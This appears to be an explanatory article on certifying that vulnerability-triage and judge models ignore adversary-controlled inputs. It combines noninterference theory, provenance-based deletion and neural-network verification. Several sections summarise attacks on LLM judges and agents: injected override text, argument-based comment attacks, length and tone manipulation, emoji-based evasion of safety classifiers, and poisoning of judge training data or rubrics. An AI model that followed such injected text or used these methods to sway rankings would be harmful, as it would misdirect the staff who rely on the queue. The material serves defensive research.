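# Certifying that a learned ranking or triage model ignores input features an adversary controls

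## What it means for a triage model to ignore a feature

A triage model is a program that decides which of many incoming items a person looks at first. Security teams use such models on vulnerability reports, employers on job applications, and moderators on flagged posts. Most of these models learn their scoring rule from data, and many are now large language models given the item and an instruction to rate it. People who gain from a particular ranking often write part of the input. Certifying that a model ignores what they write means proving, or establishing statistically with a known error rate, that nothing they put there changes the result, or that it changes the result by no more than a stated amount. Researchers on algorithmic fairness study the same formal question about attributes such as sex or race, which they call sensitive features.

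### A queue of 1,000 reports

Suppose a software company receives 1,000 vulnerability reports a day. A model scores the severity of each one from 0 to 10 and sorts them by score, and staff read the top 50. The substantive features of a report, written r, are the ones that should decide its place, namely whether the crash reproduces and which versions it affects. The controlled features, written a, are the ones an adversary can set or change, namely the tone, the length, the reporter's claimed affiliation, and any comments appended later. The split depends on who established a fact, so the sentence "this crashes every time" belongs to a, while the outcome of running the reporter's steps on the company's own machine belongs to r.

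Reporters have a motive to exaggerate. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find, and Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) note in *Narratives Mislead* that the reward typically grows with severity. Of the 9,942 public reports from the bounty platform HackerOne in the *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) dataset, 1,400 were invalid. Good writing used to be a rough sign of careful work, but according to the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), it no longer is, because anyone can now generate a report that follows all the conventions.

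An adversary may want to promote an item in this queue or suppress one. A reporter may want a trivial bug paid as a serious one. An attacker who is already exploiting a flaw would want the report about it to sink to place 400, and can try to sink it by appending comments that call it a duplicate. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage*, note that someone who plants plausible discussion could raise or lower the apparent risk in their own system, which ranks vulnerabilities by public evidence. A successful promotion wastes one of 50 reading slots, while a successful suppression leaves a real vulnerability open. Promotion can also suppress other reports, because the number of slots is fixed and 50 inflated reports will bury a genuine one that nobody has tampered with.

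### How far irrelevant content moves current models

Feng and colleagues studied the setting closest to this one. They had eight language models score 240 reports for which the vendor and researcher had agreed on a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's 0-to-10 scale. Every combination of model and prompting method overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The overrating came partly from the reports' wording, because when a reporter wrote that a flaw "could lead to" something worse, models scored the worse outcome as if it had happened.

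Most of those eight models are old now, but a small follow-up on four reports tested the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. It scored one flaw 6.1 after inferring an account takeover that the reporter had never claimed, and 4.2 when the same report was restructured to separate claims from observed effects. This is weak evidence about adversaries, because some of the overrating occurs when models fill gaps in a report with the worst case, which also happens with honest reporters.

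Isolating a feature's influence requires changing only that feature and holding the substance fixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) applies this test to models used as judges, which read two answers and pick the better one. It covers seven language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight typed decision models, which are cheaper and return a probability for each option without writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%, and tone swayed the 2026 language models about as much. The researchers acknowledge that the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect. The 2026 language models hardly react any more to the order of the two answers, which was once the best-known bias of such judges.

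Two studies measured how length and claimed affiliation affect judge models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter version, so one fixed length penalty cannot correct them all. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached source labels to answers and found that judges most preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by an ordinary human, a language model and an unknown source. The judges' written explanations often did not mention the label, so staff who audit the queue by reading the model's reasons would miss much of the effect.

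None of these cues came from someone optimising against the model. The broadest test with such an attacker is RobustJudge, a framework that Li, Xu and colleagues built for *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) to run 15 attacks and 8 defences across 13 models. The attacker is an ordinary submitter, who can write anything in the submission but cannot change the judge's instructions or see rival entries. The researchers produced deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation, summarisation, coding and mathematics, checked by hand that they were poor, and then used each attack to rewrite them. Eight attacks make a fixed change. Six of these insert set text, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions or a fake line of reasoning, one empties the answer, and one repeats it many times. The other seven search for wording that works. The judge either scored the answer alone, typically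 from 1 to 10, or chose between it and a good reference answer, with the pair shown in both orders.

The strongest attack, which combines several of the fixed tricks, succeeded in 94.55% of cases against scores and 51.06% against pairwise choices. An attack on a score counts as a success if the score rises at all, after a correction for any real change in quality, so a high success rate can reflect small rises. Attacks on GPT-5, for example, succeeded 82.82% of the time on average, but the mean corrected rise was about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairwise figure counts every failure to choose the reference answer, including mistakes the judge would have made without an attack.

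The defences did poorly. Re-tokenisation, which breaks the text into different units before the model processes it, cut attack success to 16.79% but preserved only 29.67% of the judge's normal behaviour on honest input. Delimiters and reminders in the prompt preserved over 92% of it but stopped almost no attacks. The wording of the judge's instructions could matter more than any defence. Under one attack, changing the prompt template raised the failure rate of the small model Mistral-7B from 37.5% to 96.25%. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who know which defence is in place, so the defences are probably weaker than these results suggest.

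Standard attacks barely changed the scores given by Alibaba's PAI-Judge, a commercial service. But appending irrelevant text to one flawed answer that had already been optimised made its overall score swing between about 4 and 8 as the text got longer. On the "Plus" version, the score fell to about 1 at some lengths and was near 8 at others. This is a single case, but it shows that an adversary who controls length can use it either to promote or to suppress an answer.

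*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey that screened 863 works and reviewed 45, separates attacks on a judge in use from attacks on how it is built. In a suppression attack of the first kind, inserting emojis into harmful text lowered the rate at which safety models flagged it by 12% on average, and for one model, ShieldLM, from 71.9% to 3.5%. In an attack of the second kind, poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score of a chosen candidate. Another attack edited only the written scoring rubric and cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while the judge still passed its benchmark. A guarantee that the model ignores a feature would not catch these last two attacks, because they alter the scoring rule itself. The defences in the survey are specific to particular attacks. Judges retrained on examples of one trick, a near-empty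 answer such as "Thought process:", almost stopped falling for it. Against injected instructions, the strongest defence in one of the studies covered was a committee of seven differently built models, which reduced the attack's success rate to between 10% and 19%. At that rate, an adversary who can submit ten reports would still succeed with one or two on average.

### Exact invariance and bounded influence

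What the company would like instead is a property that holds whatever the adversary tries. Write f(r, a) for the model's output. Exact invariance is the condition

f(r, a) = f(r, a′) for all r, a and a′.

For example, a reproducible crash in version 4.2 scores 6.9 whether the reporter is polite or furious, brief or long-winded.

A weaker condition is often easier to reach. If the model M makes random choices, the multiplicative bound requires that for every set S of outcomes

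Pr[M(r, a) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(r, a′) ∈ S].

The number ε measures the influence that remains. With ε = 0.1, a report that has a 20% chance of reaching the top 50 under one choice of a has between an 18.1% and a 22.1% chance under any other. With ε = 0, the controlled features have no influence on the probabilities. The form of the bound comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. The bound is useful only for randomized models, because in a deterministic model every probability is 0 or 1, so any finite ε already forces exact invariance.

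Such a guarantee has two halves, one for each adversary. Let a₀ be a neutral setting, such as a report with the free text left blank, and let δ be a tolerated change in score. To prevent promotion, it is enough that f(r, a) ≤ f(r, a₀) + δ. To prevent suppression, the company needs f(r, a) ≥ f(r, a₀) − δ. A method that proves the first inequality may not prove the second.

Guarantees also differ in how many inputs they cover. A local guarantee covers one given input, such as a particular report whose score would stay the same however the controlled part was rewritten. A global guarantee covers every input in the domain, so no possible report has a score that depends on a. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a local result need not carry over to unchecked points, and that global robustness is much harder to check. Local guarantees can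 still be useful for triage because the company can check each report as it comes in. This requires 1,000 checks a day, while a global guarantee requires one check for each version of the model.

Most research on global guarantees deals with small changes to the whole input, such as slight noise on an image. Any classifier that assigns more than one class to a continuous range of inputs has a boundary, and two nearly identical inputs on either side of it get different answers. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring consistency only where the model is confident. Controlled features do not raise the problem, because the boundary can depend on r alone. A model can therefore satisfy exact invariance everywhere and still tell serious reports from trivial ones.

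### Scores, classes and ranks

"Output" can mean the score, the class derived from it, or the place in the list, and a guarantee for one need not hold for the others. Score invariance means that the report gets 6.9 whatever its tone. Class invariance means that it stays "Medium", which on the CVSS scale covers 4.0 to 6.9, even if the number moves. Rank invariance means that it stays in place 51. Suppose the adversary behind report X appends one comment, and later a second:

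| Place | Original | After one comment | After two comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | P, 7.6 | P, 7.6 | P, 7.6 |
| 50 (last one read) | Q, 7.3 | Q, 7.3 | X, 7.4 |
| 51 | X, 6.9 | X, 7.1 | Q, 7.3 |
| 52 | Y, 6.5 | Y, 6.5 | Y, 6.5 |

The first comment changes the score of X and raises its class from Medium to High, but its rank stays the same and staff still do not read it. The second changes the rank but leaves the class at High. It also pushes Q out of the top 50, although nothing about Q, including its score, has changed. So a report's place depends on the controlled features of every other report in the queue, and a guarantee about Q's score alone cannot protect Q's place. If all 1,000 scores are exactly invariant, and the rule for breaking ties uses no controlled feature, the whole order is invariant too. If the changes in score are only bounded, whether the order changes depends on the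 gaps between neighbouring scores. A top-k certificate, which guarantees that no manipulation moves an item across the cutoff, therefore has to take those gaps into account.

Experiments show the same separation between probability and verdict. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effects of tone, order, citations and claimed majorities. On up to a quarter of the prompts in these tests, the typical typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. Across most of the tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The stability of confident verdicts offers little protection for a queue with a cutoff, because an adversary wants to change the close decisions.

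### What a certificate contains

A certificate is a claim with five parts. For the running example they might read as follows:

- The model is one particular file of weights, with its prompt and its tie-breaking rule.
- The property is that the score moves by at most 0.2.
- The domain is every report of up to 5,000 words.
- The threat model, the statement of what the adversary can change, know and query, allows any tone, length, affiliation and comments, full knowledge of the model and unlimited queries, but no influence on the crash test.
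- The error rate is the chance that the procedure issues a false certificate, here at most 1 in 1,000. For a mathematical proof it is zero, provided the proof is correct.

Change any part and the claim lapses. A new version of the model needs a new certificate. (Alpay and Alpay use the word for something else: their "evidence certificate" lists the public signals behind a score, which lets people contest it but proves nothing about other inputs.)

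Testing random rewrites bounds how often they change a score on average, but the company needs a bound on the worst rewrite. Suppose it randomly rewrites the controlled part of 1,000 reports and no score changes. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such rewrites would change a score. But if the true rate is 0.2%, an adversary who tries 10,000 random variants at home can expect to find about 20 that change the score, and a guided search would find more.

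Tests also become less reliable once attackers change the inputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges' verdicts on the outputs of attacked language models with 6,642 human labels. Earlier studies had found that such judges agree well with people, but here their accuracy was on average only slightly better than chance. The sample leans towards hard cases, because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, but an adversary would also supply hard cases. Lukassen and colleagues explicitly warn against using their bias tests to certify a judge as fair.

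A verifier is the program that looks for a proof. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if, for any network, it produces one or the other in finite time. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. In the triage queue, incompleteness costs money because the company may discard or retrain a model that was fine. Unsoundness is more dangerous because staff would trust a ranking that an adversary can still change.

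A verifier that is sound in theory can still "prove" a false property if its code has bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem. A counterexample to a "proved" property exposes such a bug, but the error is hard to detect when no attack finds a counterexample. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the program verifier Dafny to check the certifier itself. It also reports soundness faults in earlier certifiers of global robustness, some in the code and some in the design.

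## Removing controlled inputs before the model decides

The simplest exact guarantee needs no verifier. If the company deletes the controlled features before the model runs, the model can only compute some function g of the substantive ones, so

f(r, a) = g(r) = f(r, a′) for all r, a and a′.

This proof uses no facts about g, so it works for a model of any size, including a hosted one whose weights the company cannot see. The hard parts are separating r from a correctly in the surrounding code and accepting whatever the model decides without a as input.

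### Noninterference

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a system as a machine that takes commands from many users and shows each user some output. A group of users does not interfere with user u if deleting all the group's commands would never change what u sees. For example, if the commands for creating, writing and deleting a file do not interfere with u, and the file did not exist at the start, u will always find that the file does not exist, however other people use those commands.

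Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated the definition with a function called purge, which removes from an input sequence w every entry that must not have an effect. A system is secure if output(w) = output(purge(w)) for every w. Exact invariance follows in one line, because two inputs w and w′ that differ only in their controlled entries are identical after purging:

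output(w) = output(purge(w)) = output(purge(w′)) = output(w′).

The definition doesn't specify a mechanism. A system that reads the controlled entries can still satisfy it, but someone would have to prove that those entries never affect the output. Removing them completely before the model decides satisfies the equation by construction.

Rushby was mainly interested in policies that let information through only by an approved route, such as an encryption device between a private machine and a public network. In the triage queue, the company's crash test is such a route. The reporter chooses the steps that the test runs, so they can affect the ranking, but only by supplying steps that crash the software. Such policies are easy to define incorrectly. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt failed, and Rushby used a verification program to check the main theorem.

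### Why telling the model to ignore comments is not enough

A less drastic approach is to let the model read outsiders' comments but instruct it to give them no weight. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) shows that this works badly for typed decision models. Its main target was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. In an earlier study, explicit injected instructions steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target, but arguments work much better. The paper's attack, LEVER, searches for short comments that reinterpret the facts of a case, and a separate language model rejects any comment that adds a fact. Two such comments recast the phrase "best enjoyed by frat boys" in a sarcastic review as praise, and Jev's rating moved from negative to neutral.

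Because the facts stay the same, a correct decision that changes becomes wrong. LEVER flipped 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and between 47% and 67% of those made by five other models. Another language model rechecked the 75 successful attacks on Jev and found a new fact or some other violation in ten of them. Excluding those ten lowers Jev's figure to 30.1%.

Attackers do even better when they can also make assertions. In *JevBreak* (2026), text appended to the evidence made models pick the attacker's chosen wrong option in 31.6% to 99.4% of attacks, depending on the model. Among the paper's one-sentence templates, claiming that someone had already made the decision worked up to 57 times as often as giving an explicit command. Testing a model only with commands would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

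### The Provenance Gate

Wang and colleagues' defence, the Provenance Gate, relies on deletion. The application first sorts its text into a record of the case, authorised entries from people who may change the facts, and unauthorised entries from everyone else. In the triage queue, the record could hold the result of the crash test and the affected versions. Notes by staff engineers would be authorised entries, while the reporter's narrative and any public comments would be unauthorised. The procedure then runs as follows:

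1. Before any entries arrive, the application asks the model for a decision on the record alone. Call this the original decision.
2. When entries arrive, the application asks again with all of them included, which gives the full decision.
3. The gate asks once more, with the record and the authorised entries only. This gives the trusted decision. The same query carries a rule probe, a multiple-choice question about whether any entry changes the rule for deciding, as opposed to the facts.
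4. If the trusted answer lies exactly on the boundary between two decisions, the gate sends the case to a person. It also does so if the trusted decision differs from the original one and the probe gives "no" a probability below 0.5.
5. Otherwise the gate returns the trusted decision. If the full decision was different, the gate also reports that it has held back a change.

The application already makes the original and full queries, so the gate adds at most one more query. It adds none if there are no authorised entries, because the trusted decision is then the same as the original decision.

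The trusted decision is needed even when the original and full decisions agree, because untrusted input can suppress a change that trusted input should have caused. Suppose the model rates a report Medium on the record alone. An engineer adds that the crash also affects the current release, which should raise the rating to High. At the same time, an attacker comments that hardly anyone uses the affected component, and the model returns to Medium. The Provenance Gate returns High, whereas a gate that computed the trusted decision only when the full decision differed from the original would miss the suppression.

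The rule probe is meant to catch insiders' mistakes. An engineer who writes "treat anything that needs a login as Low" has changed the rule, and the gate should not quietly accept the result. Outsiders cannot write authorised entries, so a rule change that the probe misses is an error, not an attack.

Proposition 1 of the paper states that the gate's output depends on the record, the authorised entries and the question, but not on the unauthorised entries. The proof follows the steps above. The model computes the original decision from the record, and the trusted decision and the probe's answer from the record and the authorised entries. These three results alone determine what the gate returns and whether it sends the case to a person. The full decision does depend on the unauthorised entries, but it determines only whether the gate reports a held change.

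That exception matters for triage because many submitters want a person's attention. If staff open every report with a held change, a reporter can get a trivial bug read by posting a comment that flips the model's decision. The company would have to keep alerts about held changes from affecting the order in which staff read reports.

The proposition rests on two assumptions, one of which is that decoding is deterministic, meaning that the model gives identical answers to identical inputs. Jev satisfies this only approximately. When Wang and colleagues repeated their queries with no added text, 1.4% of its correct decisions changed. If the model instead samples its answers at random, a weaker guarantee still holds. The probabilities of the trusted decision do not depend on the deleted text, which is the multiplicative bound with ε = 0. The application must then store the trusted decision and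 reuse it, because if each new comment triggered a fresh query, an attacker could keep posting until the model gave the answer they wanted.

The other assumption is that only the application assigns roles, and does so correctly. If an attacker can write into the record or takes over an authorised account, the gate will treat the attacker's text as trusted and the proof no longer applies. Goguen and Meseguer left the same gap in 1982, when they set aside the problem of authenticating users. An earlier attack on Jev, called JevOut, works by inserting unlabelled sentences into the record. Inside a company, the attacker's text is more likely to become trusted when an engineer pastes a paragraph of the report into an internal note, or when a language model summarises the ticket and the application files the summary as its own.

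### Comparison with defences that read the comments

Wang and colleagues compared the gate with four prompt defences. One instructs the model to disregard the comments. Delimiting puts markers around them, datamarking replaces every space in them with a marker, and the sandwich defence repeats the task after them. The comparison also included a confidence gate, which sends uncertain answers to a person, and the rule probe alone, used as a filter to discard the comments it flags. In the replay test, they resubmitted the 75 sets of comments that had fooled the undefended Jev. In the adaptive test, LEVER ran a new search with the defence in place.

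| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Adaptive test: successes without → with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 41 of 75 (55%) | 20 → 14, of 59 items |
| Delimiting | 43 of 75 (57%) | 20 → 14, of 59 |
| Datamarking | 37 of 75 (49%) | 21 → 16, of 60 |
| Sandwich | 31 of 75 (41%) | 21 → 13, of 59 |
| Confidence gate | 48 of 75 (64%) | 21 → 13, of 60 |
| Rule probe as filter | 49 of 75 (65%) | 21 → 8, of 60 |
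| Provenance Gate | 75 of 75 (100%) | not run |

Against an attacker who adapts, the prompt defences and the confidence gate reduced successful attacks by only 24% to 38%. The confidence gate also sent 56 of 216 decisions to a person when there was no attack. The rule probe held up best. It is good at detecting comments that reframe the question's criterion, and six of LEVER's eight remaining successes against it used other kinds of argument. Prompt defences are hard to choose in advance. Of the four, datamarking blocked the most replayed attacks on three of the other models and the fewest on a fourth.

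The gate's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The gate deletes the comments, so a replayed comment could get through only because of a bug or noise in the model. Wang and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack because Proposition 1 shows that no wording can succeed. An attack on the code that assigns the labels would have been more informative, since the proof assumes that this code is right.

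The gate was tested on 18 records, each with one authorised change of fact, to see whether it lets genuine updates through. With Jev, the gate accepted all the changes. With the smallest model, kev-0.8B, the rule probe wrongly flagged 45.5% of them. The sample is small, but these failures are the less harmful kind, because they give staff extra cases to review without giving outsiders any influence.

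### Labels inside an agent

Deleting text up front is harder when an agent does the triage. An agent is a language model that calls tools, for example to open a ticket or set its priority, and untrusted text can enter partway through its work. Information-flow control handles this by labeling every piece of data and computing the labels of anything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that works this way. In its simplest form, FIDES uses two labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary code outside the model checks the labels against a policy. The strictest policy allows a consequential action only if both the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted.

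*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet trace which inputs shaped which part of a language model's output, so the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. Once an agent reads one outside email, all its later actions are therefore untrusted. In FIDES's tests, a plain agent completed 93.3% of its tasks in a simulated Slack workspace without label checks and 20.0% with them.

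FIDES and CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also published in 2025, get around this with Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern. A planning model chooses the actions but sees only the name of a variable that holds the untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads the text and returns a value. With policy checks on, no prompt injection succeeded against FIDES, after Costa and colleagues excluded three cases that the benchmark had counted wrongly. Against the plain agent without checks, 152 succeeded. These tests used GPT-4o, which is now old, but the security result depends on the labels and hardly at all on the model. The choice of model has more effect on how many tasks are completed. With checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the plain agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1.

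A triage system could enforce noninterference in this way by accepting only trusted values in the field it sorts by. If the quarantined model derived a severity score from the reporter's narrative, the score would carry the untrusted label and the policy would reject it. But designs for agents include relaxations that would be dangerous in triage. FIDES can let a policy accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, on the ground that a single bit can hardly carry an injected instruction, but in a triage queue that bit could determine whether a person reads the report.

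The theorem behind FIDES is also weaker than noninterference. It covers direct data flows, but not what an observer can infer from the path the program took. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive for useful agents. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a leak of this indirect kind in CaMeL. Their example reveals a secret bank balance, but a triage program could fail in the same way. Suppose it sets urgent to "yes" and changes it to "no" if the comments lack a certain word. If an attacker includes the word, the second assignment never runs, and the interpreter leaves the variable labeled as trusted even though its value depends on the attacker's comment.

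Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, that blocks such flows. They proved noninterference for every program in it and verified the proofs with the proof checker Lean. The theorem holds even when the model samples its answers at random. If two inputs differ only in untrusted data and the program always finishes, the trusted part of the result has the same distribution for both. If some runs fail, either because they never finish or because the checks stop them, the two distributions can differ by at most the average of the two failure rates. For example, if 1% of runs fail on each input, the probability of any trusted outcome can differ by at most one percentage point.

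That allowance is harmless in many settings, but in triage an attacker could use it. A comment that makes the run fail leaves the report without a score. This suppresses the report if the queue puts unscored reports last and promotes it if the queue puts them first.

On the banking tasks of the same benchmark, an agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies switched off. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that CaMeL performs no data-flow checks in that setting, and switching the policies on halved its task completion. So strict label tracking need not reduce task completion much, at least on these tasks. Assigning the labels is still a problem, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the choice of which parts of a model's context to label separately among the open challenges.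 For example, if a reporter types a version number and the company's laboratory then confirms it, the number should become trusted while the sentence around it stays untrusted.

### What the model no longer sees

Deletion throws away true statements along with false ones. If a member of the public correctly points out that a crash also affects the current release, the Provenance Gate holds the change back. Wang and colleagues recommend sending such comments through an authorised reviewer, who becomes an approved route in Rushby's sense. That uses up staff time the triage model was supposed to save. The problem is worst for reports that the company cannot reproduce automatically. Almost everything in them comes from the reporter, so after deletion the model has little left to rank them by.

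The guarantee does not make the decisions accurate. Without any comments, Jev answered 220 of the 300 benchmark questions correctly, and Proposition 1 ensures that outsiders cannot change any of its answers, including the 80 wrong ones. In the test with authorised updates, kev-9B followed none of the unauthorised entries even without the gate, but it was still right only 75% of the time with the gate in place. Deletion also leaves any proxies in the remaining features.

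Sometimes the untrusted text is the evidence, and deleting it would leave nothing to judge. In security operations centres, where staff watch a company's network for intrusions, logs contain web addresses and command lines that an intruder wrote, and these are often the best sign of an attack. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) therefore lets the model read the evidence and constrains the result. For alert triage, it first strips out text that looks like instructions, then applies fixed rules to the model's severity rating. Evidence that someone has abused a privileged account forces the rating to "critical". Signs of a break-in on a valuable machine, such as an encoded script on a finance computer, set it to "high", even if the model rated it "critical". If no rule matches, the model's rating stands.

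Across four models, each tested on 64 attacked cases, StateFence cut the share of wrong severity ratings from 27–56% to 5–13%. Some of those errors would have happened without an attack, so a stricter measure counts only the cases that a model rated correctly on clean evidence and wrongly on poisoned evidence. That share fell from 19–25% to 2–6%. Most of the benefit came from the rules. Stripping out suspicious text without them made all four models' ratings worse than no defence, probably because it also removed useful context.

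These improvements are large, but they come without a proof. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares state a bound on how far poisoned evidence may shift the result on average, but they call it a design target that they have not established for all runs. When no rule matches, the attacker's text can still sway the model. The rules look for fixed wording, so an attacker who knows them could try to avoid a match, or to cause one that lowers a "critical" alert to "high". The only test with attacks written around known rules had 12 cases, four of them in triage, and it included no attacks whose wording was improved by querying the model.

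## Proving that a trained model does not use the features

Deleting the features works only for a company that controls the model's inputs. An auditor who receives a finished network has to examine it as it is, as does a company that has bought a scoring service that already reads the reporter's affiliation. A verifier analyses the trained weights and looks for either a proof that changing the features never changes the output or a counterexample.

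A company that controls the input gains little from a proof of exact invariance. If f(r, a) = f(r, a₀) for every r and a, the company could replace a with the neutral setting a₀ before each run and get the same outputs without a proof. A proof of bounded influence is more useful, because it would let affiliation affect the score while guaranteeing that it never changes the score by more than, say, 0.2.

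Most of the tools come from fairness research. The models in that research are small classifiers that predict income, credit risk or reoffending from a table of data about people, and the feature the model should ignore is age, race or gender.

### A property of pairs of runs

A single run can refute some properties. For example, one score of 11 refutes the claim that a model never gives a score above 10. Refuting exact invariance takes two runs, with the same r and a different a, that give different scores. This makes exact invariance what computer scientists call a two-safety property. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* explains that checking such a property takes much more computation, because the verifier has to relate two runs that each range over all inputs.

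Ordinary robustness verifiers check one run at a time and try to prove that every input in a given set gets the same class. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) points out that this is useless for the whole domain, since only a model that makes the same decision about everybody would pass.

The standard remedy is to put two copies of the model side by side. Both copies receive the same r, while a and a′ are free, and a solver searches for values in the domain that satisfy

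f(r, a) ≠ f(r, a′).

Any values the solver finds are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the model is exactly invariant on that domain. Changing the condition changes the property being checked. With |f(r, a) − f(r, a′)| > δ, the solver searches for violations of a bound on the score change. With f(r, a) − f(r, a₀) > δ, it searches only for promotions and leaves suppression unchecked. For a classifier that answers "yes" when its output is positive, *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) requires one copy to have a positive output and the other a negative output.

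### What the verifier has to track

The networks in this literature alternate weighted sums with a simple function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Weighted sums are easy to analyse, and nearly all the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. A very small example shows why:

f(r, a) = r + ReLU(a) − ReLU(a), with a between 0 and 1.

Two neurons both compute ReLU(a) and the last layer subtracts one from the other, so the output is always r and the model is exactly invariant to a. Interval analysis, the method that needs the least computation, records only the range of each neuron. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, but the analysis doesn't record that they are always equal, so it allows their difference to be anything from −1 to 1. The resulting bound on the output, r ± 1, doesn't prove invariance. Symbolic analysis records a formula for each neuron instead. Since a is never negative here, ReLU(a) = a and the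 output is r + a − a = r, which proves that the model is invariant.

Now suppose a can take any value from −1 to 1. ReLU(a) has a bend at zero, so no single linear formula describes it. A symbolic analysis can replace it with the line 0.5a + 0.25 plus an unknown error of at most 0.25. The two lines cancel, but if the analysis treats the two errors as unrelated, it can only prove that the output lies in r ± 0.5. Splitting the range at zero solves this, because both ReLUs equal 0 below zero and a above it, so the output is r in both cases.

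Case splitting also makes these proofs slow, because n neurons with a bend can require 2^n cases. Biswas and Rajan gave a solver the two-copy formula for each of 25 small networks, and it settled only one within 30 hours.

No clever algorithm is likely to remove this cost in general. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that even local robustness is NP-hard, which means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Exact invariance is at least as hard. Suppose that h(r) is positive exactly where some network misclassifies r, and that M is a positive upper bound on h. Consider

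f(r, a) = ReLU(h(r) − M(1 − a)), with a between 0 and 1.

The output is always 0 when a = 0 and ReLU(h(r)) when a = 1, so f ignores a exactly when h is never positive. A fast test for whether f ignores a would therefore also be a fast test for misclassification.

Tracking the difference between the two copies of a model can still make many practical cases easier. Take the score r + 0.1a, with r between 0 and 10 and a between 0 and 1, where both copies share r but may differ in a. Bounding each copy separately gives a range of 0 to 10.1, which allows a difference of up to 10.1. Subtracting one copy from the other first cancels r and leaves a difference of at most 0.1. TwoSafe, the tool presented in *Differential Zonotopes*, applies this idea to whole networks. At every layer, it tracks a set of possible values for each copy and a third set for their difference.

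### Dividing up the inputs

Within a small enough region, most neurons are always on or always off, and few cases remain. Verifiers therefore cut the input space into boxes. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that approves loans based on the amount requested (here r) and the applicant's age (here a), both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The analysis has a forward and a backward part:

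1. The forward pass works out which neurons are fixed within a box. If the network can reach only one decision there, the box is fair. If at most two neurons remain open, the box is ready for the backward pass.
2. Otherwise the tool halves the box along the amount, never along age, and tries again. It sets a box aside once the box reaches a minimum size.
3. The backward pass starts from each decision and computes which inputs in the box lead to it.
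4. The tool then drops age from these sets. If the same amount appears under both "approve" and "deny", age decides the outcome for that amount.

In the example, the tool certifies amounts up to 0.5, finds that age matters between 0.54 and 0.75, and sets aside everything above 0.75.

Fairify divides the input space into a fixed number of boxes in advance. In each box, it removes the neurons that provably always output zero, then gives the solver 100 seconds to settle the two-copy formula. If the solver doesn't finish, Fairify also removes neurons that output zero in all of 1,000 random trials, which are probably inactive. A proof that relies on this second removal covers only the altered network, so Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying that network instead of the original.

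FairQuant doesn't use a solver. For each box of inputs, it pushes symbolic ranges through the network once for each value of the controlled feature and compares the two output ranges. If both lie on the same side of the decision threshold, the box is fair. If they lie on opposite sides, every input in the box is a counterexample. Otherwise, the tool halves the box along the attribute that seems to affect the output most, up to 20 times. The shares of inputs it classifies as fair and unfair are guaranteed lower bounds on the true shares. However, a box that straddles the decision boundary always has outputs on both sides of the threshold, so when r is continuous, FairQuant will leave some inputs undecided even for an exactly invariant model.

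A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and returns the number stored at the leaf it reaches, so all the inputs that reach one leaf form a box. An ensemble combines the numbers from many trees, so its score is constant on each smaller box formed by intersecting one leaf's box from every tree. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents BoxQTE, which uses a solver to list the pairs of these smaller boxes that share values of r but get different classes. These pairs give the exact set of inputs for which changing a can flip the class. If time runs out before the list is complete, BoxQTE still returns upper and lower bounds on the size of that set.

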